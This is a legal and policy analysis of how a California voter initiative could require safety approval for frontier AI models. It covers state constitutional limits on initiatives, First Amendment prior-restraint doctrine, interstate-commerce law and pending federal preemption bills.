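An initiative may cover only one subject. Courts ask whether its parts are reasonably related to a common purpose. The test is lenient, but a measure that fails it is invalid in its entirety. In *Senate of the State of Cal. v. Jones* (1999), the California Supreme Court removed from the ballot a measure that would have restricted politicians' pay and also given the court the job of drawing legislative districts. Oldham's initiative covered five kinds of harm, from job losses to threats to democracy, which it described as "distinct manifestations of a single phenomenon". A court might have accepted that, because all the duties fell on the same companies and concerned the same AI systems. A measure limited to catastrophic risk would be more likely to pass the test.

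Voters may amend the constitution by initiative but may not revise it, which means making far-reaching changes to the basic plan of government. Only the legislature, by a two-thirds vote, or a constitutional convention can propose a revision. In *Legislature of the State of California v. Weber*, Justice Goodwin Liu (2024) applied this rule to an initiative that would have required voters to approve every new state tax and legislators to approve many fees that agencies now set. The court unanimously ordered the measure off the ballot on 20 June 2024, a week before the deadline to finalise the ballot and more than a year after the measure gathered enough signatures. The justices did not try to save the lawful parts, because people who sign a petition support the whole text.

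A statute like 25-0034 doesn't amend the constitution, so this rule would matter mainly to someone who wanted to write an AI commission into the constitution. Even then, adding one regulator for one industry would be a small change compared with the measure the court removed from the ballot in 1948, which would have repealed or substantially altered at least 15 of the constitution's 25 articles. *Weber* also offers some support to anyone designing a regulator, because one of the court's objections was that the tax measure would stop the legislature from delegating work to agencies. California courts have accepted such delegation as a normal part of government for more than a century.

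An initiative must also make law, rather than carry out an existing law or give the government some other kind of instruction. In *American Federation of Labor v. Eu* (1984), the court removed from the ballot a measure that would have made the legislature ask Congress for a constitutional convention on balancing the federal budget, because such a request is not a statute. Voters could therefore set the conditions for approving AI models and create a body to apply them. A measure that refused permission for one named model would be easier to challenge as an administrative decision.

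Section 12 of Article II forbids an initiative from naming a person to an office or identifying a private corporation "to perform any function or to have any power or duty". A measure could not, for example, appoint METR as the state's official tester or give a named industry body, like the one Demis Hassabis proposed, power over releases in California. Oldham avoided this problem by letting his commission certify any evaluator that met its conditions.

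### Who can change the law afterwards

Under section 10(c) of Article II, the legislature can amend an initiative statute only with the voters' approval, unless the initiative allows changes without it. SCOCAblog's *How California lives with two legislatures* explains that giving voters the final say keeps them and the legislature from endlessly reversing each other's laws.

Many initiatives allow some amendments. Oldham's would have let two-thirds of each house amend it to further its purposes, but voters would have had to approve any change that narrowed its coverage, weakened enforcement, reduced the commission's authority or limited companies' duties to make up for harm. The table compares these rules with those for SB 53, an ordinary statute, and for three initiatives that voters passed.

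| Law | Votes needed to amend it without a public vote | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (frontier AI, 2025) | 41 of 80 in the Assembly, 21 of 40 in the Senate | None |
| Proposition 24 (privacy, 2020) | 41 and 21 | The change must further the law's purpose of protecting privacy |
| Proposition 103 (insurance, 1988) | 54 and 27 | The change must further the law's purposes |
| Initiative 25-0034 (frontier AI, withdrawn) | 54 and 27 | The change must further the law's purposes and not weaken it |
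| Proposition 22 (app-based drivers, 2020) | 70 and 35 | The change must further the law's purpose |

Courts decide whether an amendment furthers an initiative's purposes, and they can be strict. After voters passed Proposition 103, the legislature exempted surety insurance, which guarantees that a contractor or other party will meet its obligations. The California Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995) because it did not further the initiative's purposes. An exemption for small developers from a voter-approved AI law could face the same objection, even if two-thirds of the legislature voted for it.

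The companies behind Proposition 22, which classified many app-based drivers as independent contractors, tried to protect their law further by defining certain other laws as amendments to it. A state appeals court struck down those definitions because they intruded on the powers of the legislature and the courts, according to the Daily Journal's *Castellanos v. State of California*. Oldham's clause was narrower because it restricted changes to his own law without restricting laws on other subjects.

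The amendment rule is especially awkward for AI because thresholds go out of date quickly. Suppose an initiative with Oldham's amendment clause fixed its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and training became so cheap that hundreds of small companies crossed it. Two-thirds of each house could lower the number, since that would widen the law, but raising it would narrow the law and so require voters' approval. If the problem became clear in July 2027, the next general election would be 16 months away. A special election would be quicker, but Liu notes that it can't normally be held until 131 days after the legislature adopts a proposal.

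Oldham dealt with this by leaving most of the technical definitions to the commission. His interim capability threshold would have lasted no more than 150 days after the commission opened. After that, besides its yearly review, the commission would have had to update the threshold within 90 days if models outgrew it. Four of the seven commissioners could also have started an emergency review. A change made that way would have taken effect on publication and expired after 180 days unless the commission confirmed it through its normal process.

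The commission could not have changed the procedures, such as the 14-day notice for certified companies and the ban on delaying the whole industry. If that ban had turned out to be a mistake, a court might have had to decide whether repealing it would further the law's purposes. Those purposes included both reducing harm and enabling continued innovation, so supporters and opponents of repeal could each have cited them.

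### How much voters may leave to a regulator

Voters face the same limits on delegating the power to make law as the legislature does. California has its own test for such delegations, which resembles the federal "intelligible principle" test. The more a drafter leaves to a commission, the more likely opponents are to argue that voters have given away that power.

The main early case came from Alhambra, a city next to Los Angeles, where a proposed initiative would have paid firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid theirs. Residents sued to make the city council adopt the measure or put it to a vote. In *Kugler v. Yocum*, Justice Mathew Tobriner (1968) rejected the argument that the measure would let outsiders make Alhambra's law. He reasoned that the choice of equal pay was the policy and the formula only carried it out. The formula also had a natural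 safeguard, because Los Angeles had no incentive to overpay its own firefighters.

Oldham's best-practice standard worked similarly, since one company's duties depended on what another had already done. The safeguard was probably weaker, since a rich developer might adopt an expensive precaution partly because its rivals couldn't afford it, although the text allowed comparisons only between companies of similar size. Courts don't always uphold such formulas. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *A voter-approved salary setting and impasse resolution ordinance was unlawful* describes a similar pay rule in Pacifica. A trial court rejected the rule both as an improper delegation and as contrary to state labour law, and the city also won on appeal.

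Under the modern test, set out in the California Supreme Court's *Gerawan Farming, Inc. v. Agricultural Labor Relations Board* (2017), a delegation is unconstitutional only if the lawmaker leaves fundamental policy questions to others or gives too little direction on how to carry out its policy. The case concerned a system for farms and unions that could not agree on a first contract, in which a mediator could settle the disputed terms and a state board could then make them binding. The court upheld the system because the legislature had decided when it applied and listed the factors to consider, such as the employer's finances and wages at comparable firms. The board and the courts could also review the result. A private AI evaluator whose findings took effect only when a state agency adopted them would be in a similar position to the mediator.

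This test is easy to pass, and SCOCAblog's *Does California still have a meaningful separation of powers doctrine* calls the doctrine "moribund". Most of 25-0034 would probably have passed, since it listed the harms, the factors to weigh and the findings required for a delay, and let companies go to court. Its weakest point was the clause on high-risk expansions, which let the commission require its approval but didn't specify what a company had to prove to get it. The text of a true approval requirement would need to specify which models need approval, what level of risk justifies a refusal, and who has the burden of proof.

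### The coastal commission: approval with an expiry date

After bills to protect California's coast had failed in the legislature for several years, conservation groups collected signatures for Proposition 20. Voters passed it in November 1972 with about 55% of the vote. The measure created a state commission and six regional ones, and required a permit for almost any development within 1,000 yards of the shoreline. Applicants had to show that their project would have no substantial harmful effect on the environment, so a permit was denied if this remained in doubt.

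Voters had therefore created an approval requirement in the strict sense, with the burden of proof on the developer. A state appeals court upheld it in 1974. Voters also made it temporary. The commission had until December 1975 to send the legislature a plan for the whole coast, and its powers were due to end about a year later. In 1976, after hard bargaining, legislators replaced the commission with a permanent one.

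An expiry date would suit an AI measure well. It would let voters require approval while the danger was unclear, and let legislators write the permanent rules after a few years of experience, without the limits on amending an initiative. It would also give the industry a second chance to defeat the rules. AI companies can also move training runs to another state, an option that coastal builders lacked.

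### Insurance prices: prior approval survives in court

Before 1988, California insurers set their own rates without the state's approval, according to the California Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm v. Garamendi* (2004). Proposition 103 required them to get approval from the insurance commissioner and made the commissioner an elected official. An application is deemed approved 60 days after public notice unless the commissioner decides to hold a hearing. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2023), Proposition 103 passed by 51.1% to 48.9% and was the only one of several insurance measures on the ballot to pass. Insurers had spent tens of millions of dollars on the campaign, including on rival measures.

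Proposition 103 also ordered insurers to cut their prices to at least 20% below the level of November 1987. For a year, an insurer could raise them again only if it was "substantially threatened with insolvency". Insurers sued at once. In *Calfarm Ins. Co. v. Deukmejian*, Justice Allen Broussard (1989), writing for a unanimous court, upheld most of the law but struck out the insolvency test. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the court found that forcing companies to sell at less than a fair return for a year violated their right to due process. Consumer Watchdog's *Text of Proposition 103* notes that the commissioner then had to work out a fair return for each company.

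The court also struck out a provision for a nonprofit corporation to represent policyholders, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 103*. Although the corporation did not yet exist, the measure identified it closely enough to break the rule in section 12. The justices kept the rest of the law because they thought voters would have wanted it even without these parts.

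*Calfarm* shows that voters can require prior approval across a whole industry, and that a court will remove an invalid clause if the rest of the measure can stand without it. The ruling on fair returns poses less of a threat to an AI law, because a state can keep a dangerous product off the market without guaranteeing its maker a profit. It would matter more for Oldham's requirement that companies compensate for job losses. He limited those payments to amounts roughly proportional to the harm, and companies could have reclaimed advance payments if the predicted losses did not occur within three years.

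Oldham also listed the "core" parts of his law that should survive if a court struck out other parts. He named registration, the commission, the safety category and the penalties, but left out the section on certification and delay. In the worst case, California would have had a commission that could register and fine AI companies but not delay a model.

### The privacy agency: pressure moves to the regulator

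In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, collected enough signatures for a privacy initiative, then withdrew it when the legislature passed a privacy law instead. Business groups soon asked legislators to weaken that law. Mactaggart then proposed Proposition 24, which voters passed in 2020 with about 56% of the vote. It created the California Privacy Protection Agency, whose five board members are chosen by the same four offices that would have appointed Oldham's commissioners. The agency has at least $10 million a year in guaranteed funding. It can write rules and impose fines, but companies don't need its permission to launch a product.

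Its rules came late. The law called for the main rules by July 2022, but the first set was not final until March 2023, more than two years after the vote. Rules on automated decision-making took until September 2025. An AI commission that moved at that pace would finish its first thresholds after several generations of models had been released and replaced. Developers could also be unable to get approval in the meantime unless the law contained interim rules, as Oldham's did.

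The agency's experience also shows that an initiative protects its text better than it protects the regulator's decisions. In 2025 the agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decisions after objections from business groups and Governor Newsom, without any amendment to Proposition 24. A voter-made AI commission would face the same pressure every time it revised a threshold.

### Europe's version can only ask

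EU citizens have no equivalent power. Under the European Citizens' Initiative, organisers have a year to collect a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. If they succeed, they can present their case to the European Commission and at a public hearing in the European Parliament. The Commission has six months to reply, but it doesn't have to propose a law.

In *Puppinck and Others v Commission* (2019), the EU's top court confirmed that the EU treaties let citizens invite the Commission to propose a law but leave the choice to the Commission, which must give reasons that judges can review. About 1.7 million people had signed a petition against EU funding for activities that destroy human embryos, and the Commission had declined to act. A European petition to require safety approval for frontier models could therefore get a public answer, but the Commission, Parliament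 and the Council would still have to make any law. This process gives companies more chances to lobby against an idea and officials more chances to improve it.

### Is the ballot a good route for an approval law?

The best argument for an initiative is that legislators may never pass an approval law. Companies can lobby against a bill clause by clause. Such lobbying removed the proposed regulator from SB 1047, and New York's bill lost its ban on unsafe releases after the governor objected. Once voters pass an initiative, lobbyists can't get the text rewritten in the same way. Voters passed Propositions 20 and 103 despite well-funded opposition.

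Companies can use the ballot too. Proposition 22 came from companies such as Uber and Lyft, whose side spent more than $200 million, and its seven-eighths rule makes it very hard for legislators to change. Collecting signatures costs millions of dollars, which a frontier developer can easily afford but most of its critics can't. An AI company could write its own mild approval law, with a similar amendment rule to keep the legislature from strengthening it.

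Drafting is the other weakness. Liu points out that a bill can go through hearings, several committees, amendments and compromise, while voters can only accept or reject a finished text. He takes no view on which process is better. In a 2010 article that CALI excerpts, Anya Stein argues that laws made without this deliberation tend to be short-sighted. The contradictions in 25-0034 support her argument, since a committee would probably have asked whether high-risk models needed approval or only notice. Bills can contain mistakes too, as the FRONTIER Act does, but Congress can correct them with an ordinary vote.

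Voters also cannot be expected to find such problems themselves in a 28-page text. Klaus and colleagues report that Californians like having the power to make laws but find many initiatives too complicated. Voters look to the names of supporters and opponents for guidance and tend to vote no when in doubt.

A campaign can get some of the benefits of both routes by qualifying a measure and then bargaining. For about a decade, state law has let proponents withdraw a measure before the election, so the legislature can offer a bill in exchange. That bill would go through committees, and legislators could later update its thresholds by majority vote. They could also weaken it the same way the following year, a risk that led Mactaggart to return to the ballot in 2020.

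## Could free-speech law or federal law strike down an approval requirement?

A ballot measure that satisfies California's constitution must still comply with the U.S. Constitution, and Congress can override it at any time. Free-speech law would probably allow an approval requirement based on what a model can do, if decisions came quickly and a court could review them. A state could probably delay a model's release within its own borders. Congress is the bigger threat to state approval laws, since several bills of 2026 would displace them. The United States has never had an approval requirement for frontier AI, so predictions about how courts would treat one rest on older cases.

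### Why judges distrust licences to publish

Under the First Amendment, courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that stop speech before anyone publishes it. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a ban.

The rules for licensing speech come from a case about a film. Maryland made cinemas submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a theatre in Baltimore, showed one without submitting it, although the state admitted that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction and required three safeguards:

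- The censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the speech.
- Until a court rules, the censor may hold the speech back only for a short, fixed period.
- The court must decide promptly.

In 1971 the Supreme Court set time limits for cases in which customs officers seize obscene imports. The officers had 14 days to go to court, and the court had 60 days to decide. In a 1990 case about licences for adult businesses, the lead opinion relaxed the requirement that the government go to court, partly because a business that needs a licence to open has a strong incentive to sue for it.

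### Is a frontier model speech?

A developer can demand these safeguards only if the approval rule restricts speech. The developer could argue that the model's code, weights or output is speech.

The best-known case on code is *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the human-readable source code of an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for him 2–1. It held that source code is a form of expression because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. The export rules failed the *Freedman* test because they set no firm deadline, allowed no court review and gave officials almost unlimited discretion. The Commerce Department used a later version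 of the same regulations against Anthropic in June 2026.

The *Bernstein* opinion binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The opinion also left open whether the machine-readable version of a program is speech. The Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later the Second Circuit, in New York, agreed that code can be speech but still upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for breaking the encryption on DVDs. It did so because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

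Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. A developer could reply that nobody can read a music file either, yet free-speech law protects music. The free-speech argument is strongest for a company or university that publishes weights for other researchers to study. It is weaker for a company that keeps the weights on its own servers, since it publishes nothing until the model answers someone.

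Courts have barely begun to consider whether an AI model's answers are speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. In a 2024 social media case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether choices that a platform leaves to an AI get the same protection as choices made by people.

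Developers will still make this argument. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would force it to retrain or constrain its chatbot Grok, and so change what Grok expresses. A company could make the same argument against a regulator that approved its model only if the model refused more questions. The Cato Institute also worries that the risk of political retaliation is especially high when a product can create expressive content.

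### The reply: approval regulates what a product can do

Supporters of approval would answer that the government can test a model's abilities whatever opinions it expresses. Courts apply a milder test when a law's purpose is unrelated to the content of speech. The law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, although about 170 million Americans used the app. The Court accepted the government's concern about China collecting their data. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a permit rule unrelated to content needs only clear standards and access to a court, not the *Freedman* safeguards.

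This reply suits some dangers better than others. When a model breaks into a network or copies itself to another computer, the law can forbid that act regardless of what the model writes in the process. But a model that teaches an amateur to make a pathogen does harm through the information it gives. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the government argued that a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups regulated conduct. The Supreme Court disagreed because the people who sued wanted to communicate a message. It required a stronger justification for the ban, but upheld it on national security grounds. A refusal to approve a model because of biological weapons risk might likewise face a harder test and still pass.

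The closest parallel is probably a 1979 case in which a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case months later, after a newspaper published similar information. An order against publishing a model's weights could become pointless in the same way if a rival released a comparable model.

Oldham tried to settle the free-speech question by declaring in Initiative 25-0034 that it regulated AI systems "as commercial products and services" and did not regulate the content they generate. A court would look at how the commission used its power, not at that label. Most of the measure would probably have counted as product regulation, but its category for threats to democracy covered manipulation of public discourse through AI-generated content. If the commission had delayed a model because its political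 arguments were too persuasive, it would have been judging speech. China's approval tests, which cover political content, would almost certainly be unconstitutional in the United States.

### Testing the designs against *Freedman*

Suppose a court decided that releasing a model is speech and applied *Freedman* in full. The table shows how four designs would do.

| Design | Longest wait before a court has to be involved | Who must prove what | Likely result |
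|---|---|---|---|
| Default ban without deemed approval | No limit | The developer proves that the model is safe | Fails |
| Notice and objection (25-0034, uncertified company) | 45 days, then up to 180 under a delay order | The commission makes written findings, and the company must sue | Doubtful |
| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | Up to 45 days under a provisional order | The secretary justifies the order to a hearing officer, and the company can sue only after a final order | Doubtful |
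| Court-ordered block (Anthropic's draft) | None, since the model stays available | Commerce proves the danger to a judge | Passes on procedure |

Deemed approval, which lets a developer proceed if the regulator misses its deadline, would help the default ban survive a free-speech challenge. The American AI Security Act, for example, would limit the wait to 60 days, although the developer would still need a quick way to challenge a refusal. The notice-and-objection rule in 25-0034 sets deadlines, but they total 225 days, which is hard to call brief when the Court gave customs officers and judges 74 days combined. Oldham promised expedited court review, but without a deadline for the judge's decision.

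*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let a developer sue early to argue that the emergency power or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It is less clear that a developer could sue early to argue that a particular order violated its free speech. After a final order, judges would review the secretary's reasons deferentially, whereas in free-speech cases they normally examine the key facts themselves. Most of this problem would go away if a judge confirmed the order early.

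Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* best because nobody would stop the model until a judge had heard the evidence. But a judge's order can also be a prior restraint, as in the Pentagon Papers case. If releasing the model counted as speech, Commerce would need both strong evidence of grave harm and the right procedure.

### Can one state hold up a national product?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not favour local businesses over outside ones or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law.

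The leading modern case, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), was about California's Proposition 12, a 2018 ballot measure. It bans the sale in California of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs in spaces too small to turn around in. California buys about 13% of the pork that Americans eat but produces very little, so nearly all the farms that had to change were in other states. All nine justices rejected the argument that a state law is invalid simply because it has large practical effects elsewhere. They split five to four on whether the law's burden on trade was too great for its benefits, and the majority dismissed the producers' claim.

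A law that delays sales of an AI model in California looks much like Proposition 12, because companies would have to follow Californian rules to sell there, as pork producers do. If the law treated local and outside developers alike, it would probably survive. The ruling leaves some room for a challenge, because six justices kept the test that weighs burdens against local benefits, and the Court has struck down neutral state rules on trains and trucks that disrupted national transport. A developer could argue that a model serving the whole country from a few data centres is more like a railway than a pork product. That argument is weaker if the company can easily switch off a feature in one state.

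The California-only clauses in 25-0034 make sense against this background. The measure claimed no power over activity "wholly outside California" with no material connection to the state. A company would not have had to change a model for users elsewhere, and the commission could not have found a safeguard inadequate just because it applied only in California. If a safeguard could not work for Californians without affecting everyone else, the commission would have had to consider alternatives. It could have set conditions on training only if the training took place in California on Californian infrastructure, or used Californians' data illegally. Those conditions would usually not have applied to a training run directed from San Francisco on computers in Texas.

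These clauses would have greatly reduced the burden on national trade. Suppose a model earns $5.5 million a day in the United States, with 12% of sales in California, in line with its share of the population. A 180-day delay would cost about $990 million in sales if it applied nationwide and about $119 million if it applied only in California. However, a court weighing burdens against benefits would also notice that a delay in California alone would do little against a harm that crosses state lines, such as an epidemic.

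In a similar dispute over Colorado's law, xAI argued that the law reached too far because it applied to any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever a company had built or used it. No court ruled on that claim either.

### The president cannot override state law alone

Federal law prevails over state law, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can expressly override state rules. A state rule is also overridden if a company can't obey both that rule and a federal law, or if the rule obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A valid federal regulation can have the same effect, but an agency needs authority from Congress to write one.

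President Trump's executive order of December 2025 tried to limit state AI laws without a new statute. It told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge those laws, and it denied certain federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A Justice Department memo told the task force to argue that such laws regulate interstate commerce unconstitutionally, conflict with existing federal regulations or are otherwise illegal, as CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts this with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, in which Congress restricted state rules. The task force has to win in court to displace a state law.

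Neither free-speech law nor federal law had struck down an approval requirement by the end of November 2026. Two weeks after xAI sued Colorado over its AI law, the Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring and authorising discrimination. The state replaced the law in May, before any court ruled. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which a federal scheme would preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

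Political pressure has worked faster than lawsuits. In a February letter with no legal force, the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

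### What the bills in Congress would leave to the states

Congress clearly has the power to override state approval laws for frontier AI, including ones that voters pass, but it is uncertain whether it will. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

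The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced the next month, overrides less state law. Its section 9 bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside evaluation, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Outside evaluation expressly includes any requirement to obtain "approval as a condition of" developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a state could therefore not enact a safety approval requirement for frontier AI.

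The ban also covers more developers than the federal rules that would replace state law. The Act regulates only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but section 9 protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a model below that threshold turned out to be dangerous, neither the Act's emergency power nor a state approval rule could stop its release.

Under the bill, states could still apply general laws, such as negligence law, to AI companies, and could regulate the businesses and people who use AI. A state could require approval for chatbots aimed at children, because the bill preserves laws that protect minors. It could also refuse to buy any model that had not passed an outside safety review, since the bill lets states set rules for their own purchases. A ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, like the one New York dropped, might survive because it would require no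 disclosure, audit or report, but a developer would argue that any lawsuit to enforce the ban was an outside evaluation of its safety practices.

The meaning of "new" is also unclear. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although all three existed before the bill. In exchange, state attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would be put on hold.

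| Text | State rules it would override | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Laws on AI development, for three years | Laws on other subjects |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | New duties on developers for disclosure, outside evaluation (including approval) and incident reporting | General laws, rules for users, protection of minors, state purchasing |
| Trahan's November outline | State laws weaker than the bill | State laws that protect people more |
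| Senate draft | State AI laws, with no published detail | Not known |
| Anthropic's draft | Some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Apparently, laws on other subjects |

The entry for Anthropic's draft comes from Baker Botts. If the draft's wording resembles section 9, it could also rule out state approval requirements.

Oldham tried to protect his measure from bills like these. He wrote that a federal law could displace it only by expressly overriding state AI rules or by making it impossible to obey both laws. But a state can't set that limit, because federal courts also strike down state laws that obstruct federal goals.

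### The fight over one national rule

The main argument for a single national rule is that a developer normally sells the same AI model in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. According to Broadband Breakfast, the group expects preemption to save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, though the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The argument is stronger for approval laws than for disclosure laws, which add paperwork, because separate approvals could give the same model a different release date in each state.

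States reply that Congress has not given them a rule to defer to. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that the industry would use it to challenge state laws in court. Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who signed the letter and wrote the bill that the White House opposed, said that "three years is a lifetime in AI." *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. An approval requirement would apply to those risks. He seems to object mainly to a federal law that blocks state rules without replacing them.

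Democrats in Congress have moved in the same direction. Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill in December 2025 to bar the use of federal money to carry out Trump's order. The Institute for Law & AI described Trahan's acceptance of broad preemption in the June draft as a compromise. Her November outline largely reverses that position by making the federal law a minimum that states may exceed.

If federal law sets a floor, someone has to decide which law is stricter. Suppose a state law is stricter than the federal law about releases, because it requires approval first, but weaker about accidents, because it gives developers 30 days to report one instead of three. A court could compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule, and its choice would determine whether the state's reporting rule survived. Without the full text of Trahan's new version, it is too early to say which method she would choose.

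The political obstacle may be larger, because Trump might veto a federal floor. He wants a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a floor would let states add burdens. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate, about 31 and 11 votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him. If neither side gets its version enacted, states will keep the power to require approval, within the limits set by free-speech and interstate-trade law. Democrats will control 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, so more states may try to use that power.
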